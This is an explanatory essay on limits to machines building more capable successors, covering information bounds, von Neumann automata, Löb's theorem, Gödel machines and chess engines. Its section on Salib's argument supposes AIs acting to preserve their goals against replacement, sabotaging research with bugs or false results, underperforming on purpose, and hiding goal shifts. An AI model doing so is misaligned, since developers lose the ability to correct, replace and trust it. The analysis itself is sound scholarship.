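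In the invented game, p is the designer's 2,300 bits and x is what play revealed, which takes about 3,000 bits to describe. So the finished machine cannot take much more than 5,300 bits to describe. Without any input, it could not take much more than 2,300.

The bound is very strict when every builder in a chain of successors is deterministic and receives nothing from outside. The nth successor can then be reconstructed from the first program and the number n, by running the chain for n steps. A million generations therefore add only the 20 or so bits needed to write the number one million, plus a few to mark where the number ends. To this extent, the claim that a maker cannot put into a thing more than it has is valid.

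But K measures the length of a description, and length is a poor guide to ability. The million coin tosses have an enormous K and can do nothing. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would be short, since the rules of chess fit on a page or two. Given enough time, it would beat every player in the world, but it would take far too long to be usable. The best moves in chess, unlike those in the invented game, follow entirely from the rules. A program that learns by playing against itself, as some modern chess engines do, may therefore go from hopeless to unbeatable with almost no increase in K.

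What it gains is the result of a long computation. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of this in 1988 and called it logical depth. The depth of y is the shortest time in which any program of nearly minimal length can print it:

depth of y = min { running time of p : p prints y and |p| ≤ K(y) + s }

The number s limits how many bits longer than the minimum the program may be. Without this limit, every string would be shallow, because a program that contained the string could print it at once. A million zeros are shallow, since the short program for them is also fast. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program is little more than the list itself. A string is deep when it has a short description that takes a very long time to unpack. A slow process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, but Bennett proved that a quick process can do so only with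 small probability.

Checkers gives an idea of how much computation this can take. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after computations that had begun in 1989. The answer was implicit in the rules, but no human player could have worked it out. Its depth is a guess, because there may be a quicker route to it that nobody has found.

A builder can therefore add ability to a successor in at least two ways. It can let in outside information, which raises the limit on K, or it can run a short program for a long time, which leaves K almost where it was. A person with a simple learning procedure and a warehouse of computers can do both. (Whether the builder can prove anything about what comes out is a different matter.)

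### Conservation of information

Some writers, such as Eric Holloway, draw much stronger conclusions from results of this kind. His fable *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* appeared in Mind Matters, which is published by a centre of the Discovery Institute, an organisation that promotes intelligent design. In the fable, an inventor offers a king a machine that will invent new things for ever. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine is 100 lines long. The adviser argues that after 1,000 inventions, each with some element that none of the others has, the shortest recipe for the whole collection must be at least 1,000 lines, which contradicts the fact that the 100-line machine produced it. Holloway concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate", and that the human mind therefore cannot be a computer program.

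This argument works against a sealed, deterministic machine, and is essentially the bound on K. But the machine in the fable also uses randomness. A recipe for its particular 1,000 inventions has to include the random choices that led to them, so 100 lines are no longer enough and the contradiction disappears. An invention also doesn't have to be new in Holloway's sense to be worth having. Every theorem in Euclid follows from about a page of assumptions. People take in information through their senses all their lives, so their originality isn't evidence that they escape the bound.

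The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks made a more careful argument in papers published in 2009 and 2010. If a blind search finds its target with probability p and a better search finds it with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the "active information" in the better search. For example, if the blind search succeeds one time in a million and the better search succeeds half the time, the active information is about 19 bits.

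Dembski and Marks then ask how anyone would find such a good search. If the possible searches succeed with probability p on average, then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. In the example, that is at most two searches in a million. The difficulty of finding a good search blindly, measured in bits, is therefore at least as great as the advantage the search gives. They call this conservation of information, and argue that when evolution succeeds, something must have put the information in beforehand.

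The arithmetic is correct, but the critics reject the averaging, which treats every conceivable search as equally likely, including searches suited to worlds with no order in them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, criticised an earlier version of the argument in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007). He pointed out that if all assignments of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing one letter of a genome would be as disastrous as replacing all of it with random letters. In fact, most real mutations do little harm. Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist, and Tom English, a computer scientist, argued in 2015 that ordinary physics, in which things mostly affect what is near them, already makes fitness smooth enough for natural selection to do far better than blind search. Ashby had said much the same about continuity in 1956.

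A defender of Dembski and Marks can answer that the information must then be in the laws of physics, and ask who put it there. That may be a good question, but it is no obstacle to building successors, because every builder lives in this universe and can use its regularities without having designed them.

Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) experimented with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors. They rewarded the programs for performing logical operations, the hardest of which was to compare two binary numbers and mark where they agree. Programs that could do this evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the experimenters rewarded only the hardest operation. Marks, Dembski and a colleague argued that the rewards for simpler operations had supplied the information. Those rewards did matter, but they were a test, and the experimenters did not write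 the programs that passed it. If conservation of information allows a builder to write a test and get back a design it could not have written, then it allows everything the builder needs to make a successor more capable than itself.

### Evolution and von Neumann's automata

Biological evolution is the largest case of this kind, and no builder wrote the check. When organisms failed to reproduce, their genes disappeared. Kelly describes natural selection as a very dumb process, governed by "the single yes/no of death". One death can carry at most one bit, and most deaths are accidents that carry much less. But by an estimate Yudkowsky cites, at least 10^30 organisms lived before humans, so the process could work even if nearly all of those deaths were wasted. Its products show the waste, and in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Stanisław Lem mocked evolution at length as a short-sighted and illogical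 designer.

Evolution refutes the claim that only a mind can produce a mind, unless a greater intelligence was behind it all along. Kelly considers that explanation too, and no observation could rule it out. But evolution provides little evidence about whether humans are above the successor threshold. Kelly doubts that they are, though his evidence is old. The only promising case he mentions is Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997.

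In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann observed that living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and that over long periods their descendants have become more complicated, whereas factories usually make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and has to be if everything about the part must be somewhere in the machine. If this held for all makers, a machine that made machines would make simpler ones, which would make simpler ones still.

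His solution was to separate the builder from the description of what it builds. The design has four parts:

1. A constructor, which can read a description of any machine and build that machine from parts lying around it.
2. A copier, which copies descriptions without acting on them.
3. A controller, which has the constructor build the machine described, has the copier copy the description, and puts the copy inside the new machine.
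4. A description of the first three parts.

Von Neumann's automaton, once started, makes a complete copy of itself, including its description. If the description also covers another machine, F, the automaton produces F along with the copy. A simpler device that cannot read descriptions can make only what its own structure provides for. The complexity of what an automaton makes stops depending on its own complexity once it can read descriptions, which explains the minimum level of complication in von Neumann's lecture.

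This is consistent with the bound on K. A constructor that takes 10,000 bits to describe can build a machine that takes a million, if somebody gives it a million-bit description. The constructor is much simpler than the machine only if the description is left out of the count. Von Neumann's automaton can therefore build a better designer once it has the plans for one, but it has no part that would draw them up.

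Random changes might give a thing more than its maker has. Von Neumann considered what would happen if one altered the description. A change to the part that describes the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But a change to the description of F would produce a slightly different F, which the offspring would pass on to all their descendants. Most of these changes would make F worse. But if better versions of F helped automata survive, the good changes would accumulate, and after enough generations the automata would carry plans that nobody had written.

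## What a builder can prove about a successor, and why it might decline to build one

Von Neumann's automata improve through accidental changes, most of which are harmful. A builder with something to lose might want a guarantee before it makes a successor, such as a proof that the successor will believe only true things or pursue the same goals. Mathematical logic limits what a builder can prove about a successor, and such a limit is the evidence in one argument that a chain of ever more intelligent successors is impossible.

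### Ranking agents by ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) argues that, under idealised assumptions, a machine that designs another without help must be more intelligent than the one it designs. He measures intelligence using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity.

The ordinals begin 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of these. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later by ω² and ω^ω. The ordinals go up without end, but every descending sequence of them is finite. Someone counting down from ω must step to a finite number, say a million, and then has at most a million steps left.

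An ordinal is computable if a computer program can represent it. In Alexander's scheme, a program is a "notation" for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a notation. The program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program above | The program for 1 | 2 |
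| A loop that adds another "Print" each time round | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, for ever | ω |
| Print the loop | The program for ω | ω+1 |

A program that prints itself is not a notation, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

In a sequel, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander explains how he arrived at this scheme. He wanted to describe a machine that can write machines like itself. "A program that prints programs" describes only the ability to write programs, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" adds only one more level. His definition covers every level.

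Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes intelligence. Getting from 5 to 6 requires only another "Print", but getting to ω requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop, and later stages require further ideas. No program can print all the notations and nothing else, because it would itself be a notation and would have to rank above itself. So no machine can reach every stage. He concedes that an AI could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

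His idealised agent is a machine in an empty room that spends eternity listing the facts it knows. Everything it knows is true, and it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose programs it knows to be notations. An agent that recognises the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no others, has rank ω. If it also recognises the loop, its rank is at least ω+1.

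### Why the builder outranks what it builds

Suppose that agent X builds agent Y, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X must then have the higher rank:

1. Left alone for ever, Y would list every program that it knows to be a notation.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints the same list. It doesn't have to run P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
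4. A program that prints only notations is a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. P's ordinal is the smallest one above everything on Y's list, which is Y's rank.
6. So X knows a notation for Y's rank, and its own rank must be higher.

If Y builds Z on the same terms, Z ranks lower still. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so this chain of successors must end. Whether or not rank measures intelligence, there can be no endless chain in which each agent knows the next agent's code and knows that the next agent is truthful.

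The theorem doesn't establish when the chain will end, though. A chain that begins at rank ω could drop to rank one trillion at the next generation and then continue for a trillion more. Alexander compares the chain to a mathematical game about a hydra, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually. He also accepts that Y might be much faster than X and better at practical problems. An AI could therefore start a very long series of better and better engineers, each knowing slightly less about large ordinals than the last.

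### Ways around the theorem

Y might learn something after X has built it. Alexander replies that Y will have made only finitely many observations at any time, so we could tell X what they were and then compare the two. But that gives X information it didn't have when it built Y. If a mathematician teaches Y that some enormous program is a notation, which neither machine could have worked out alone, Y may outrank the X that built it, and X can catch up only if someone teaches it the same thing. The theorem applies to builders and successors that get no outside information, or the same outside information.

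Building at random doesn't help. If X picks one of several designs at random and knows that the result will be truthful, it must know that every one of those designs is truthful. X therefore outranks all of them.

Alexander proposes collaboration as a way around the theorem. X and another agent, X′, each write part of Y's code and keep it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows the whole code, so Y need not rank below either of them under the theorem. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce for ever without an occasional second parent. If a single agent built both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y might outrank its parents but not that agent. Alexander suggests that people worried about losing control of AI could limit the variety of AIs, and in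 the extreme case build only one.

Hiding code from a builder helps only by removing one of the theorem's assumptions, since it doesn't make the builder any more able. The other assumption, that the builder knows its product is truthful, fails far more often in practice. Developers of a learning system can have all of its code and learned parameters and still not know whether its outputs are true.

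For the same reason, the theorem does not apply even to an exact copy. An agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy has the same rank. The agent cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it was truthful itself, and the theorem would imply that it outranks itself, which is impossible. So a chain of exact copies can continue forever without a decline in rank.

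### The Löbian obstacle

Alexander's agents only list facts, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that act. They wanted an agent that would approve building another very much like itself, with similar goals, which would approve another in turn, as identical tiles cover a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a purely logical system, an agent trusts its descendants when it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

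The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ, even though □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

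Suppose a builder acts only when T proves that the action will achieve its goal, G. It is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule.

1. The builder cannot predict each thing the successor will do. If it could, it would have little use for a more capable successor.
2. It does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b achieves G.
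3. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T supports this step only for actions that T can already prove achieve G.

The successor may be perfectly reliable, but the builder cannot prove this by a general argument about how the successor reasons. The builder therefore has to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building it. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so being finite does not by itself free a real machine from this problem.

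### Partial remedies

The builder could use a stronger formal system than its successor does. Let T1 be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true. A builder using T1 can approve a successor that uses T. If T2 adds the same axiom about T1, a builder using T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, and so on. But each successor has to use a system one level weaker than its builder's, so a builder that starts with T10 can have only ten generations of successors. The descent resembles the one in Alexander's theorem.

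Logicians have found infinite sequences of theories in which each theory can prove that the next can be trusted, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes one. Alexander says that such sequences work only in languages weaker than those his agents understand.

A builder can also trust its successor too much. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent in an endless series can either press it or build a successor that acts only if it can prove that the button will get pressed. An agent that trusts its successor completely can leave the button to that successor. If every agent does this, nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

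Another remedy is to stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. One probabilistic method is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

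In the long run, a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives that statement roughly 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem rules out this sort of trust for an agent that relies on proof. However, the guarantee covers only later beliefs and holds only in the limit, whereas a builder has to decide by a particular date whether to trust the actions of a particular successor.

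Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximize expected value. They define one agent as trusting another when the first would not prefer to modify the second. Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan for every situation in advance. Such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But because it has already made all its decisions, it has no later ones to trust.

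Their other theorem covers an agent that decides one action at a time, and needs a stronger assumption. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, red looks better each time, and it ends up with $5. This agent would benefit from rewriting itself to choose green. The theorem assumes that such problems never arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

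### The Gödel machine

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and a utility function, which measures success. Part of the code searches for proofs. When it proves that a rewrite would bring more expected utility than continuing to search, the machine carries out the rewrite. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

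This works well when the proof can compare old and new code directly. If a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time, the machine may be able to prove that it should switch. The Löbian obstacle returns when the benefit depends on decisions that the rewritten machine will make later. If a new proof searcher is useful only because its future rewrites will be good, the old searcher may need to prove that proofs from its own axioms are reliable in general. It cannot prove this, so it may never make the change, however good it would be.

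Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) object in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that the machine stays within what its original axioms imply. It can replace those axioms only with theorems that follow from them, and can change its utility function only if the change counts as an improvement under the old one. This restricts what the machine can come to accept more than it restricts what it can do. A chess program, for example, can become far stronger without going beyond what the rules imply. Schmidhuber's design also lets the machine turn its observations into new premises.

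Developers have since built systems that keep the cycle of rewriting and replace the proof with a test.

### Building without a proof

Alexander's theorem implies that a truthful agent that knows its own code can build an agent of higher rank than itself. Suppose X is such an agent. It writes a new agent, X+, that knows everything X knows, and gives X+ a copy of X's code and the axiom that X is truthful. Because X is truthful, the axiom is true, and X+ is truthful as well. X+ now knows X's code and knows that X is truthful, so by the theorem it has the higher rank.

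X has done this without collaborators or outside information, but it cannot know that X+ is truthful. X+ can build X++ in the same way, and the ranks can keep rising for any number of generations. Turing studied a similar series in 1939, formed by repeatedly adding to a theory the statement that it is consistent. A builder that relies on T can likewise write a successor that relies on T1, even though T cannot prove that T1 is sound.

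These results therefore limit what a builder can certify, but they restrict what it builds only if it refuses to build without a certificate. An agent that builds X+ takes a risk, because if X believed something false, X+ would have the same false belief and an axiom endorsing it.

The risk matters more in a long chain. If each generation has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong unnoticed, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent over 1,000 generations and about 63 per cent over a million. A builder that plans a million small changes therefore has good reason to want proofs. A builder that plans 20 large changes could accept a risk of one in a thousand each time and still have about a 98 per cent chance that none goes wrong unnoticed.

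A proof also covers only what its axioms describe. A builder might prove that its successor will maximise a certain number, and then discover that the number doesn't measure what the builder wanted.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that a machine able to build better machines will keep doing so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts that AI systems may become able to build better ones, but thinks most of them would have good reason to refuse, because they would have difficulty passing on their goals.

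Salib starts from the standard argument that AI endangers people. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. It is also hard to align a system, which means making it pursue the goals its builder intends. None of these premises requires the builder to be human. An AI that builds a more capable AI could lose control of it in the same way, and so could an AI that retrains itself, since the retrained system may have different goals.

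Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a successor that gets credit only for the clips the successor makes, it has built a competitor. So it might give the successor the same measure of success as its own. This may still fail, because a system can learn a goal that only resembles the one its training rewarded. The first AI might have learned to value bending wire, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor would then increase the total output of paper clips without serving the first AI's goal of bending wire.

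Systems do learn the wrong goals in this way. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, always with fewer keys than chests. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. An AI might try to copy its actual goals into its successor, but in current systems those goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

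What an AI does, Salib argues, depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system with its own goals. His initial ratings of the danger to people are:

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
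| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognise the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then become able to improve themselves, and then become able to align the improved systems. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs advanced skill at AI research. Alignment is likely to come last because presumably few of the capable systems it could build would share its goals. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib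 therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

He adds that alignment would be likely to come early only if it were easy, in which case people would probably solve it too. But an AI that has learned to align successors with its own goals is no safer for people whose goals differ. Alignment may also be easier for some AIs than for others. A machine with one simple, precise goal might pass it on more easily than people could pass on theirs.

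*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, an unsigned post, makes the same case more boldly. It argues that a misaligned AI cannot make a fast series of improvements unless it can solve alignment itself, because no capable agent would willingly build a more powerful one that might not share its goals. But agents take risks when the alternative is worse. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it, and gives its goals a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it does nothing. Building a successor with a 30 per cent chance of sharing those goals is then the better bet. Salib himself notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones.

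### Small steps, many AIs, and developers

An AI could also improve in ways that put its goals at little risk. It could run on faster chips, use more memory, build narrow tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes when they finish a task. It could test each larger change on an isolated copy and discard any copy whose goals seemed to have shifted, and each safe improvement might make it better at checking the next one.

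Salib agrees that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but says that a much faster mind might come to have different priorities, and that building a chip factory would be hard to hide. He is less convincing about the smaller steps. They might not take an AI very far, but his prediction of a plateau depends on them running out near human level, which he doesn't show. Testing on copies may also fail, because a copy whose goals have changed may have reason to hide the change.

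Competition is another problem for the prediction. If 50 AIs can each build a more capable successor, and each has a 95 per cent chance of declining, independently of the others, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Salib replies that the first AI able to improve itself will have no rivals, and that later ones may coordinate better than people do, by showing each other their code or predicting what exact copies of themselves will do. But code that consists of billions of unreadable numbers reveals little about what a system will do. If AIs could read each other's intentions that well, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem, and so would have less reason to decline.

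The most direct reply is that the AI may not get to decide. Its developers can train the next system even if the current one has reason to object. They can also divide the work into tasks in which the issue never comes up. An AI asked to make a piece of code run faster will usually do it without considering whether the code will help train its replacement. Salib doesn't count this as self-improvement, because his argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals, but he considers tools that improve AI without any awareness of goals a serious danger.

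An AI with such goals might still resist. Salib suggests that AIs could corrupt research data, add bugs to code or produce false results that lead researchers to dead ends. Developers might then see a system that is oddly worse at AI research than at other work of similar difficulty, and they would have to determine whether it was unable or unwilling to do the research.

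## How chess programs came to outplay the people who wrote them

Chess programmers write a program, play it against other programs, and keep the changes that win, without first proving that a change is an improvement. Programs made this way can beat their authors because they search further ahead, learn from results, or combine what many players know.

### Shannon's scoring rule

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon set out the design that most chess programs followed for the next half century. He calculated that a machine examining a million lines of play a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move if it followed every line to the end of the game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120.

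His program therefore stops after a few moves and estimates who is ahead. Shannon's example of a scoring function amounts to

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

where each letter stands for White's number minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for weak pawns and m for legal moves. The king's value of 200 makes losing it worse than losing everything else. Most beginners soon learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, so the formula contains very little chess knowledge.

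The program combines these scores with a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

An invented position shows what happens when the program looks further ahead. The program plays White, material is equal, and the scoring rule counts only the pieces. White's queen can take a pawn that Black's bishop defends. White can also move a knight to attack Black's king and queen at once, or make a quiet rook move.

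| White's move | Score at once | After Black's best reply | After two moves by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Knight attacks king and queen | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Quiet rook move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program looks only at its own move, it takes the pawn. If it also examines Black's replies, it finds that Black's bishop can take its queen, and it rejects the capture. If it searches two moves by each side, it finds that Black must move the king out of check, that its knight can then take Black's queen, and that Black can recapture the knight, for a net gain of six points. The program has no rule about double attacks. It finds this one by searching, using a scoring rule that a player who knows only what the pieces are worth could have written.

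In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson measured the effect of searching deeper by matching copies of his program Belle that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Each extra move by one side added about 200 Elo points, a lead that gives an expected score of 76 per cent, although the gains shrank at greater depths. Deeper search helps in chess but not in every game. The computer scientist Dana Nau constructed artificial games in which it makes minimax choose worse moves.

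Shannon thought a program that examined every move to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a million a second. The program might also stop in the middle of an exchange and count a queen it was about to lose. He proposed that the program follow captures and checks until the position was quiet, and ignore moves that looked pointless. One chess master, asked to think aloud, had considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

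Later programmers found a method, called alpha-beta search, that skips moves without any risk of missing the best one. In the invented position, once the program knows that the rook move is worth 0, it can reject the capture with the queen as soon as it finds Black's reply that wins the queen, without examining Black's other replies. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the method roughly doubles the depth it can reach in a given time.

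Shannon also considered whether the machine could outplay its designer. Since the designer can work out by hand what the program will do, he can "in a sense" play just as well, but it would take him far too long. Shannon thought the machine might well be stronger if both had equal time, and added that it would not get lazy or overconfident. Ashby wanted a machine that outplays its designer by learning, not just by calculating faster.

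### Deep Blue and its grandmasters

IBM's Deep Blue was a very large version of Shannon's design. According to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, it had 512 special-purpose chess chips and evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second, enough to evaluate Shannon's billion positions in five seconds. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

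Between the matches, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on testing the program and developing its chess knowledge. He and three other grandmasters also prepared a library of opening moves for it to play from memory. In the last game, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, and Deep Blue answered with a knight sacrifice from the library. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

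The second game gives a better idea of what the search contributed. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on one move, five times its usual allowance, because its first choice looked worse the further it searched. It instead played a quiet bishop move that astonished Kasparov, who suggested that a person had intervened. Later in the game, the program gave Kasparov a chance to draw by perpetual check, in which one side checks the other's king endlessly, but he missed it and resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the program searched deeply enough to find the bishop move's advantages, but the draw was a few moves too deep.

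Six games are weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, especially since an opening blunder decided one and Kasparov resigned another in a drawn position. They are much better evidence that it was stronger than its builders, because the engineers were not players of Kasparov's class and nobody would have expected Benjamin to beat him in a match. Deep Blue applied Benjamin's chess knowledge to far more positions than he could ever examine.

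### Samuel's checkers program and Wiener's warning

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a higher-level program that would adjust the numbers in the scoring function based on the results of games, but he knew of no practical method. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found one for checkers and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

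Samuel's program scored each position twice, once directly and once by searching ahead. Suppose the direct score is +2 but the search gives −1. The search score takes later moves into account, so it is probably more accurate, and the program reduces the weights of the features that made the position look good. After enough of these adjustments, the direct score starts to predict what a search would find, and a search that uses the improved scores is like a deeper search.

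Samuel also had the program play against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights throughout each game, while the other, Beta, kept its own fixed. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost too often, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, such as dropping the feature with the largest weight, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play.

Samuel gave the program 38 features that he thought might matter, but did not specify their weights, or even whether each was good or bad. He reported that the program became better at checkers than he was after 8 to 10 hours of play. It beat a checkers master, Robert Nealey, in a much-publicised game in 1962, but lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title in 1966.

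In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener took such programs as a warning that learning machines might devise strategies too fast for their programmers to follow, and that people might understand what a machine was doing only when it was too late to stop it. Samuel replied that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

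Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". About checkers, both men were right. Samuel chose the program's aim and the rule for adjusting its weights, but he couldn't predict the weights or the moves they would lead to. This was harmless because winning at checkers was exactly what he wanted the program to do. Wiener worried about machines whose aim turns out to be slightly different from what their owners want.

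### AlphaZero's training loop

Samuel still had to think of the features. The AI company DeepMind did without them in AlphaZero, a program that starts with the rules of a game and learns the rest by playing itself. It repeats four steps:

1. **Network.** A neural network takes in a position and gives each move a probability. It also gives the position a value v between −1 and +1, which predicts the result. Its parameters are random at first, so its early predictions are worthless.
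2. **Tree search.** The program explores possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values, and moves it has seldom tried.
3. **Game result.** The program plays the moves on which the search spent most effort, with some randomness for variety. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
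4. **Retraining.** Another program adjusts the network's parameters to bring its predictions closer to what happened. The new network then plays the next games.

The retraining program tries to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. In the second term, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the share of the search that went to each move, so the term is large when p and π differ. The third term penalizes extreme values of the parameters, θ.

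Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 60 per cent of its effort on that move because it keeps leading to good positions. Retraining pushes the network's probability towards 60 per cent. The next search therefore examines the move earlier and has time to look further ahead. Early in training, the only reliable information comes from the end of the game, where checkmate is defined by the rules. The network learns to recognise positions just before a checkmate, then positions that lead to those, and so on back towards the opening.

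Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and first outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess engine built on Shannon's plan, after four hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games. One chip would have needed about five years to do the same work.

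In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. So a program that is better at choosing which moves to consider can win while examining far fewer positions.

An earlier match was more open to dispute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, with both programs given a minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the fixed minute and a small memory allowance had handicapped his program. The later 1,000-game match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero also comfortably won DeepMind's matches against a newer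 Stockfish and one with a strong opening library.

People still designed the network, the search and the retraining program. But they put in no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and AlphaZero found and regularly played the most popular human openings by itself. Separately trained copies beat the leading programs at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist had written down successful rules of thumb for Go. A program that plays Go better than any person therefore cannot get its strength from a scoring rule that somebody already had.

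### Engines since AlphaZero

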